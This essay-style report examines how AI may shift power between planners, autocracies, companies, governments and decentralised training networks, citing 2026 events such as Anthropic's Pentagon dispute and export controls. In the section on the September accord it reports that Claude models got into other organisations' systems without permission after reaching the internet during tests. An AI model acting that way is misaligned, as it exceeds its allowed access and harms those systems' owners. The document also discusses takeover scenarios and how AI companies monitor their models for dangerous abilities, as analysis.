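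Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI could succeed where earlier computers failed, and give the example of a chain of cafés. If only the local manager understands the neighbourhood's tastes, she should own the ovens, because she will then work harder at learning what customers want and can keep the benefit if she falls out with the chain. Once AI can extract the same knowledge from sales records, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and can coordinate all the cafés. An early version of this appeared in the 1980s at Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose head office used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

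A state could do this with tax records, electronic payments and factory sensors. It would gain even if it used AI only to allocate electricity, freight and computing time somewhat better than it does now, and left everything else to markets.

One reply is that much knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but can't put it into words. Cosmos Institute's example is a bank manager who senses during a conversation that a borrower is in trouble. A model could train on recordings of such meetings, but deciding what to record takes the same judgement the model is supposed to replace. This reply has lost some of its force because Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could replace, and some cars now drive themselves.

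A stronger reply is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People discovered that they wanted one after it went on sale. Even with perfect records of every earlier purchase, a planner would have had to guess whether it would sell. A superintelligence might guess better, but only a launch would show whether it was right. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, similarly writes that planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because of the nature of productive knowledge (Wall Street Journal, quoted in DBx, 2026).

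Both replies apply to an economy in which central planning replaces the market. They are much weaker against China, which has kept its markets. Chinese firms can launch a product like the Walkman and go bankrupt if nobody wants it, while officials watch the results and decide what to support.

AI could also move decisions away from the centre. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as knowledge about marketing and supply chains. With AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand as well as a large chain, and might no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of companies supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. Central planning gains from AI only if the centre's ability to use it grows faster than everyone else's, and a state can influence this balance by deciding who may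 have the strongest models.

### What people hide from a feared ruler

People who live under a dictator may choose not to share what they know, even when they could explain it. Karpa and colleagues describe how officials manipulate statistics when their superiors judge them by the numbers. They also describe a dilemma that censorship creates for the regime. Without honest elections or a free press, it does not know what its citizens really think, so it cannot tell which opponents it could buy off and which it would have to repress.

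Machine learning could worsen an authoritarian ruler's misjudgement of public opinion. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people in a province oppose a policy and that one in ten of those opponents dares to say so. The records will show 3 per cent opposition, and collecting ten times as many will only make that wrong estimate more precise. The ruler might have discounted the same figure from a governor with a career to protect, but he may trust it from a machine. If he then enforces the policy more harshly, people will become more frightened and next year's records will be less accurate. The government could keep an uncensored model for its own use, but frightened people would still supply the data.

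Some information is hard to fake. Cameras record who was in a public square, whatever those people would say about it. This helps explain why facial recognition could reduce unrest without revealing its cause. Satellite photographs and electricity use can expose a factory that reports false output. An autocrat would therefore know much more about production than about public opinion.

If the police become better at stopping protests before they begin, China's central government also loses one of its few independent sources of information about its own officials. It can learn about a corrupt mayor from a local protest, and some scholars think it tolerates news of local unrest for this reason.

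A ruler who badly misjudges public opinion could still run a good AI programme, because engineers can see for themselves when a training run fails. His ignorance is a greater threat to the regime's survival, since he might win the race and then be surprised by a revolt.

### How much control is too much

China today falls between authoritarian and totalitarian rule and has moved in both directions within living memory. Karpa and colleagues treat state control as a continuum, with more control doing more harm to creativity.

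Smart authoritarianism depends on the Party choosing to leave some things uncontrolled, so it could not survive total control. Once the state ran every company, university and newspaper, rulers would be back in the king's dilemma between stagnation and the risk of revolt, and would have chosen stagnation.

A totalitarian government could still mobilise resources, though more crudely. It can move steel, electricity and engineers to a project even faster, because no private owner can refuse. But it would lose the rival firms whose competition shows which design is best, and some of its scientists would try to leave, as many did from Nazi Germany.

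The police would collect more data than ever. However, the commercial gains that Beraja and colleagues measured came from private firms that sold to shops and were free to develop products for them. A state without such firms would have plenty of video but fewer people with a reason to find new uses for it.

AI planning would matter most to a totalitarian state, which would have no markets to rely on. It would also be least likely to work there, because a planner without market prices would depend on reports from people too frightened to tell the truth. Better machines would help with the calculations but would not make people report honestly.

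Even so, a totalitarian state can do a great deal by mobilisation alone. North Korea, one of the most closely controlled countries in the world, tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 despite its poverty and isolation. That was 61 years after the first American test, and North Korea used physics that others had worked out. A state like that might eventually build AGI in the same way if the methods were public and it could get the chips, but to build it first, it would have to work out methods that nobody had published.

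## Companies against governments, and who would hold control

Private companies hold most of the unpublished methods that a latecomer would need. In 2025 Bostrom knew of no frontier AGI project run by a national government. Some writers conclude that companies are the real contenders, since they own the models, employ the staff and control most of the compute. Others expect governments to take over once ministers understand the stakes, because governments control the law, the courts and the army and can decide who gets electricity. The race between companies would then become a race between states.

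### Companies that act like states

The political scientist Ian Bremmer calls the present world order "technopolar". In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space, because they write and enforce the rules there. After rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google shut out Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, all without a court order. During the war with Russia, Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, and in 2022 Musk refused to extend it to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

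AI could give companies more of this power. An office, hospital or army that relies on a model also relies on the company that runs it, which can alter or withdraw the model or raise its price. A company can also sell in a hundred countries and raise money in most of them, whereas a ministry can draw only on its own taxpayers and lenders.

Trump's return to office tested the argument that technology companies are outgrowing states, and the companies did poorly. In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. Bremmer wrote that year that technology companies and the American state were fusing, which is a rather different claim.

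The best historical case for a company outgrowing states is the East India Company, which English merchants founded under a royal charter in 1600. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and from 1765 it collected the province's taxes. By 1803 it had around 200,000 soldiers, more than the British army. It conquered much of India but remained under Parliament's control. When it ran short of money in 1772, it had to ask the government for a loan, and Parliament attached conditions. In 1784 Parliament put the Company's political decisions under a government board, and in 1813 it ended the Company's monopoly on Indian trade. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown.

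The East India Company defeated states weaker than itself but lost to Britain, which had granted its charter and where its directors lived. Parliament took 85 years to end the Company's rule, from the first regulating act in 1773 to the transfer of its powers to the Crown in 1858. If AGI arrives within a few years, a company might need to stay ahead of its government for a much shorter time.

### Bostrom's company with owners everywhere

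Bostrom's open global investment model would keep AGI in private hands but subject to a host government's laws, with ownership spread as widely as possible. In one version, several companies compete. In another, a single American firm, "AGI Corp", leads with help from the US government, which could subsidise it, hold back its competitors and let it buy them up.

Anyone in the world could buy shares in AGI Corp, including governments and citizens of rival powers, perhaps capped at 20 per cent for each country. Different classes of shares could partly separate votes from profits. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Everybody could buy class A, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity would hold a significant portion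 of the shares. The host government could still forbid unsafe products or stop development altogether.

Bostrom gives practical reasons for preferring this to a state project. Courts and investors already understand property rights, whereas a new body would have to earn their trust quickly. Rivals who own part of the leading company would have a little less reason to race or sabotage it. The companies' current owners and staff might also accept the plan, since it resembles what they already have.

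Bostrom argues that a company-led project would also be fairer than an American state project, which would leave out about 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If the remaining 4.2 per cent share something equally and nobody else has any, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. For world share ownership, Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92. The company's advantage is small, and both distributions are very unequal. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the money further, but the comparison leaves out who makes the decisions.

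The model's main weakness is that the host government might seize the company once it became rich or militarily vital. Bostrom thinks AGI firms would be easier to seize than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves by spreading factories across politically important districts. An AI company employs few people relative to its value, and voters may blame it for unemployment.

Bostrom proposes several ways to deter a government from seizing the company. Leaders would promise not to nationalise it, preferably in laws and treaties. The company would keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad. Influential people at home and overseas would own shares and lobby to protect them. He also suggests that foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to data centres in the United States. For example, nine countries could each send a regular signed message, and the machines would run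 only if at least four arrived. Six countries could then shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but five could not.

Washington would have to allow such a switch on its own territory, and a government planning a seizure would probably remove it first. Foreign control over American data centres could also become the official reason for the seizure. The shareholders look like a better defence, because they can act through Congress and the courts without installing anything.

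### When the first project becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, examines what happens if one project gets far ahead of all others. Its builders have to decide whom the AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If recursive self-improvement then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would command systems that might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board would then be a world government in practice, and only it could decide whether to hand power back.

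Whether this happens depends on how fast the self-improvement goes, how long it lasts and how much the project depends on outsiders. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to achieve this, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over or threaten to. If a company came close to AGI, officials would therefore probably turn it into a state project in haste.

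The note concludes that the possibility of a world government strengthens the case for governments leading from the start. Corporate boards were never meant to exercise political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore them. The note favours a coalition of democracies, so that if one member turned authoritarian the others could resist. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because one vote per person would reward whichever country increased its population fastest, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, and countries outside it would receive benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly, and the note leaves out many other considerations.

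Bostrom expects a company and a government to restrain each other, because each can obstruct the other. Forethought expects this restraint to fail when one of them has superintelligence. They differ partly because Bostrom intends his model for the years before full superintelligence and expects people to rethink governance after that. Forethought's scenario also requires a project that can do without its suppliers, and the leading companies are far from that today.

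### Governments that take charge

Wartime control of American industry is the best historical case for expecting governments to take over. The federal government took control of the railways in December 1917 and ran them until 1920. In the Second World War it mostly left factories with their owners but told the owners what to make. Car companies stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after he defied a wartime labour order.

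The owners generally made profits and got their businesses back. So a government can direct a company without owning it. A president's power to act alone was also limited. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so.

A government that wants control of an AI company today has tools ranging in force from ordinary contracts to outright ownership. The American government used several of them in 2026.

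### Contracts, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Bostrom points out that Washington controls arms manufacturers partly by being their main customer. It has less of this power over AI companies. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, according to AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026). Even at that maximum, the contract was worth little more than one per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.96 billion according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

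Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court record that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

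Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had usually kept for firms such as Huawei that had ties to adversaries. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In May eight AI companies agreed to put their systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

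The Pentagon's case was about who commands the military, and a senior official told CNN that it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command", as Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business*. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management, and an army is in an awkward position if it has to check its supplier's terms during a war. Anthropic's side is that a seller may decide what it sells, and that surveillance law may lag well behind what AI makes possible.

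The label hurt Anthropic less than Hegseth intended. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found it inconsistent for the Pentagon to call Anthropic a danger while discussing the use of its newer model, Mythos. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026), the government also conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

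Anthropic lost the other case. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk in the department's systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former security officials, from both Republican and Democratic administrations, backed it in a brief. They warned that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive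 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

Anthropic has kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, although the Pentagon still wanted its models. The Pentagon could do without Claude because several other companies had models good enough to replace it. If one company had been far ahead, the Pentagon would have had a much stronger reason to force it to comply.

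### Export rules

Export law proved far more powerful than the contract. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round its safeguards.

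The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, as The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* notes. The Indian Express calls the controls the first major use of American export law against AI models rather than chips.

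This is the best evidence from 2026 for the view that governments hold control. One letter took a leading company's best products off the market, without anyone first passing a law or winning a lawsuit. Anthropic's international reach, which Bremmer treats as a source of power, made the company more vulnerable, because a firm with only American staff and customers could have ignored a ban on foreign users.

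### Licences and voluntary promises

No federal law requires an American company to get a licence before it releases a model. A presidential order of June 2026 set up government vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that developers may choose whether to take part. Soon after the order, OpenAI, which had just seen Anthropic switch off its best models, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

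The September accord between Trump and six companies, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leaves most of the checking to the companies. Besides the outside auditor and the board committee, it asks each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and attempts to hack other systems, and to have a separate internal team check that the monitoring works. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the emphasis on hacking to recent incidents, including four disclosed by Anthropic in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet during tests.

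The internal teams are due in December, at the same time as the auditors, CNA reports, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies choose their own auditors, and the Accord has no penalties. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the original White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

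The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) finds that the Accord went in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what Trump called "self-policing". The Accord does state that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Since the government has shown little wish to slow the race, the Accord is better evidence of what officials currently want than of what they could do.

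### Compulsory orders and nationalisation

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. According to Bostrom, the government can also use it to force companies to disclose what they are able to make. Hegseth proposed using the Act against Anthropic but did not do so, and days after the proposal he declared the company a risk. Judge Lin thought the proposal and the declaration contradictory, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential. The Act is well suited to goods like tanks and steel, but it is less clear that a court would let officials use it to make a company retrain a model to do things it had trained the model to refuse.

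Nationalisation would be the strongest measure, and the US government has not tried it on an AI company. The steel ruling suggests that a president would need Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation. Anthropic's market value reached around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, more than a quarter of annual federal spending. A government could reduce the price by regulating the company harshly beforehand, although it might then have to justify doing so in court.

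The government might also gain less than it expected from taking over a company, because engineers can resign and rival companies would want to hire them. The German state could keep Zeiss's optical works running because the machines and workers were in one place, but a research laboratory depends mostly on its people, and its model weights start going out of date at once. The threat of resignations would protect companies less as AI took over the research, because the government would need fewer of the people who might leave.

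### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows how founders can keep control of a company after selling shares to the public. Members of the public can buy class A shares, which carry one vote each, while strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders hold, through a jointly owned company, a single class F share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and each founder who remains has one vote on how to use it. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters, however many shares they buy.

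The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds a single class T share and elects four of the seven directors, so the founders do not choose most of the board. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that founder control can also end. If fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the class F share disappears without payment. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, which makes a sudden takeover of the board difficult.

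As in Bostrom's model, investors around the world can own part of Anthropic's profits, and votes are separate from money. But Bostrom wanted both profits and votes to be widely distributed, whereas at Anthropic a dozen people hold nearly all the power. The company's reason is that investors might otherwise push it to put profit before safety.

Anthropic's structure protects it from its shareholders much better than from anyone else. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to "either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Five months earlier, it had switched off its best models on the government's order. It also depends heavily on suppliers. The Tech Portal reports commitments of about $895 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, equal to about 13 years of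 revenue at the third quarter's rate. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to the same article. The self-sufficient project Forethought describes would have to replace all of this.

### Beijing and its laboratories

China's government rarely needs an emergency order to control AI companies, because it does so through routine administration. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained. The US government does not routinely give its AI engineers similar instructions, and American laboratories can lose their best engineers to competitors abroad.

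Beijing also intervenes in companies' deals and purchases. Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce began examining whether the sale complied with its technology export rules. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large Chinese technology firms to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. Such an order helps Chinese chipmakers but leaves the model builders with worse equipment.

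Unlike the United States, China has a licensing system for AI releases. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator if it offers the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The rules also require such services to uphold "core socialist values". These controls are strongest before a release, because neither Beijing nor the company can recall a model's weights once they are published.

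State direction can slow a laboratory down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, that the training kept failing, and that the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and had to delay the model's launch. One anonymously sourced account is weak evidence, but the delay is what Frey's theory would predict.

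Ant Group and Anthropic fared very differently after disputes with their governments. Days after Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, his payments company, which would have raised more than $34 billion. Anthropic criticised the Pentagon and sued it, losing in one court and winning in another. Nine months after the dispute began, it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale on record.

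### What each side lacks

A company has no army and cannot levy taxes. Its ownership of anything, including its model weights, depends on a state's courts and police. It needs permission to build a data centre and connect it to the grid, and Anthropic warns investors in a filing that political opposition to data centres is becoming better organised. A company can also go bankrupt. In a conflict with its host government, it therefore relies on other parts of the same state, above all judges and legislators, to restrain the executive.

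A government lacks people who know how to build a frontier model, and it usually can't offer the pay and freedom that would attract them. It can't easily raise money from foreign investors who want a share of the profits, hire across borders on a large scale, or sell its services to the many countries that distrust it. It is also slow. Bostrom compares developing AGI to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgement because nobody can write regulations fast enough. He suggests that officials might need to work inside the company, which would make it hard to separate the company from the government.

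Governments willing to use force would usually win an open conflict with companies. But in a free society, a government that uses force against them faces lawsuits, compensation claims and lost cooperation, which leaves companies considerable room to act independently. Authoritarian governments face far fewer such consequences. Companies are therefore most plausible as separate contenders in free societies, where the freedom that protects them also lets them refuse to work with their own country's military.

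### If the host state falls

Companies have often outlived the states they operated in. Siemens, founded in Berlin in 1847, has survived the German Empire, the Weimar Republic and the Nazi regime. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, senior managers of the electronics company Philips escaped to the United States, and the company moved its legal seat to Curaçao, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It ran its foreign business from exile and returned after the war.

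A successor state that abolishes private ownership is much more dangerous to companies. Russian companies did not survive the Bolsheviks' nationalisations after 1917. The optical firm Carl Zeiss split in two and survived. In 1945, American troops moved dozens of its managers and scientists west from Jena before Soviet forces arrived. The managers and scientists started again in West Germany, while the original works became state property in the East.

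An AI company could move its most valuable asset abroad more easily than Philips or Zeiss could, because it can copy a model's weights to another continent in hours, but its data centres would stay behind. Most of the world's AI compute is under American control, so if the United States collapsed or a new regime seized its industry, a laboratory in exile would have to find chips and electricity elsewhere while everyone else was looking for them too. Bostrom's plan to spread data centres among several countries would help with this problem as well as protect against seizure. The new host country would still have its own laws and security services, and reasons to take control of an AGI developer that depended on its power stations.

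## What decentralised groups can build

An AI laboratory that lost its host country would need a new one, as Philips and Zeiss did. Supporters of decentralised AI want to build models without a host country or an owner. They argue that if people in many countries train a model together on their own machines, no government can seize it and no board can decide alone how to use it. Several groups have trained working models this way. The strongest, *Covenant-72B*, performs about as well as a good openly released model from 2023.

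### The case for having no owner

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record kept on many computers so that no single operator can rewrite it). In 2023 he described his view of technology as "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. Buterin wants faster progress in technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them, such as encryption and vaccines. He takes seriously the risk that superintelligence escapes human control, but he also fears that one group will control it and that nobody will be able to remove that group. In each of nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly over it, though his followers are not representative of the public.

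Ben Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that runs on a blockchain, in 2017. He thinks AGI should spread as the internet and the Linux operating system did, with many contributors and no owner. The open-source movement, whose members publish software for anyone to inspect and change, also wants AI development to be open. Pluralis Research's *a third path protocol learning* argues that open-source AI does not yet exist. Outsiders can download Meta's Llama models, but they cannot see the training data or help build the next model.

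Decentralisation also allows many experiments at once. Anyone with a few chips can try an idea that the managers of every laboratory have rejected, much as an American inventor turned down by one investor can go to another. Scattered machines are better suited to small experiments than to one enormous training run. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes plans to use its network for ablations, sets of training runs that differ in one ingredient, to see which version works best.

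The weakest part of the case is the claim that nobody could misuse a model that nobody controls. A dictator could not command such a model, but nobody could cut off a criminal who used it either. Buterin has partly accepted this. In January 2025 he suggested that, if legal liability proved too weak a safeguard, the world might need a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only while three international bodies kept signing weekly permissions, which would give those bodies a good deal of power.

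Enthusiasts also appeal to history. Fair Observer compares today's data centres to IBM's mainframes, which lost their dominance to the personal computer. But each personal computer did useful work by itself, whereas training a large model requires thousands of chips to act as one machine. Whether scattered computers can do that is an engineering question.

### Training with slow connections

In ordinary training, many chips hold copies of the same model, and each reads a different share of the text. Each chip calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The chips average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and repeat the process hundreds of thousands of times. No chip can continue until the averages arrive.

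Inside a data centre the exchange takes a fraction of a second. Epoch AI calculated that one exchange for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, would take about eight days over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Training needed roughly 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this called DiLoCo. Each participant trains a copy of the model alone for many steps, then sends the others only the total change. The participants average these changes and continue training from the result. In their tests, participants could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

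Participants can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers. From each block it sent only the 64 largest, rounding each to 2 bits and adding 12 bits to record its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146, and the update to all 72 billion parameters from about 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each participant added the part it had not sent to its next update, so small changes in a consistent direction would eventually be sent.

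But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the drift gets worse as more participants join. Going from one participant to eight lowers the model's quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to reach the same quality.

DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the entire model, so ordinary home computers can't take part in training large ones. *Agora*, a system built by Pluralis Research, instead splits a 32-layer network into seven stages and gives each machine one stage. A machine processes a piece of text through its own layers and passes the result to a machine at the next stage. The corrections then travel back along the same route. Uncompressed, each result would be about 671 megabits and take several seconds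 to send over a good home connection. Pluralis designed the model so that each stage passes on about 51 numbers per word instead of 5,120, which cuts the traffic 100-fold.

This approach gets easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data each stage must send but quadruples the computation it does, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for one another.

Slow connections matter even less in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the successful attempts. Contributors can generate attempts anywhere, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, and send back only the results. In INTELLECT-2, run by the company Prime Intellect, more than 800 nodes did this, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning,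 so a growing share of their work might suit scattered machines.

### Paying strangers to train

Covenant AI let anyone join the training of Covenant-72B without approval, so a stranger might submit rubbish, copy someone else's work or try to sabotage the model. Earlier large training runs over the internet avoided these risks by admitting only approved participants.

Covenant AI used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI work. A program called a validator assigns each participant its own text to train on. It then samples the participants' updates to the model and measures the model's error on a little text before and after applying each one. If an update helps more on random text than on the participant's own share, the participant has probably not done the assigned work, and the validator gives it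 a negative score. The scores decide whose updates enter the average and who earns money. Before averaging, the system scales every update to a typical size, so that no participant can dominate by sending very large numbers.

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, compared with 65.6 per cent for Llama 2, a Meta model of almost the same size from July 2023. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, such as choosing a sensible ending for a passage, where it scored 84.3 per cent and Covenant-72B scored 80.6. Meta trained Llama 2 on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant AI could use cleaner public collections of text than existed in 2023, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Clark (2026),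 in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024.

Anyone could take part in principle, but it was expensive. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and about 20 took part at a time. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of renting those chips at about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. Cruz leads a rival project and has an interest in stressing the cost, but the hardware requirement comes from Covenant AI. Fewer participants joined than the company had planned for, and it had to extend the run.

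### Home computers, with a gatekeeper

Pluralis-8B comes closer to the popular idea of decentralised AI. Pluralis trained the model, which has 8.6 billion parameters, with Agora in May and June 2026. Contributors needed one good graphics card, 80 gigabytes of memory and a fast home connection. Over 40 days machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but training continued. The network did 63 per cent as much training per unit of computing power as a data centre would have.

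Pluralis admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, and 404 of the 612 computers that asked to join never got in. Pluralis counted 330 contributing nodes in total, although Fair Observer wrote that the run used "thousands" of chips.

Pluralis also kept more control than the word "decentralised" suggests. It ran a single program, called the Authorizer, that decided who could join, assigned each machine its stage and could expel a contributor by refusing to renew their credentials. The company's own machines did all the work in the first and last stages and some of it in every stage between, so Pluralis was the only participant with every part of the model.

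The company intends to make future models impossible to extract from the network. This could solve the problem of who pays for training, because contributors would own the model jointly and could charge for its use. But nobody could download the model, study it in private or keep a copy if the network shut down, freedoms that matter a great deal to the open-source movement.

### Bigger models, shorter runs

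Several projects have since announced larger models, usually citing their parameter counts. Parameter count is a poor measure of a training run, because a developer can start training a huge model and stop almost immediately. A fairer measure is the number of operations used in training, which is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of training tokens.

Orion-100B's makers stopped training the 100-billion-parameter model after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, having used about a 700th of the compute of Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026) points out that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, before Covenant-72B, though its announcement compares the two by parameters rather than tokens. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-connected nodes.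 The newest run listed in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, from September 2026, was a test of the system with a 13-billion-parameter model.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
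| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Marin (donated chips, not over the internet) | from September 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion in use at once | 18 trillion (planned) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Marin, in the last row, shows another way to build AI in the open. It began at Stanford University in 2024 and publishes its code, data recipes and experiments as it goes. Open Athena, a non-profit, employs its full-time engineers. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the compute, and pretraining was due to end on 1 December 2026. This gift provided about five times as much compute as the largest internet run in the table. Although Marin's work is public, the project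 depends on a donor who could decline to pay for the next model.

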